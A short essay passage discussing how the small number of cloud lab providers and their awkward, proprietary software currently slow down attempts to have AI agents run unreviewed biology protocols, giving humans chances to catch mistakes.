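For now, practical obstacles also slow down anyone who wants a machine to run an unreviewed protocol. The forum post *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* counts only a handful of companies that sell access to cloud labs. Each has its own software for specifying experiments, and asking an AI agent isn't enough to get a protocol running. The extra work gives people a few more chances to notice a mistake, but it comes from software that is awkward to use, which companies have good reason to improve.
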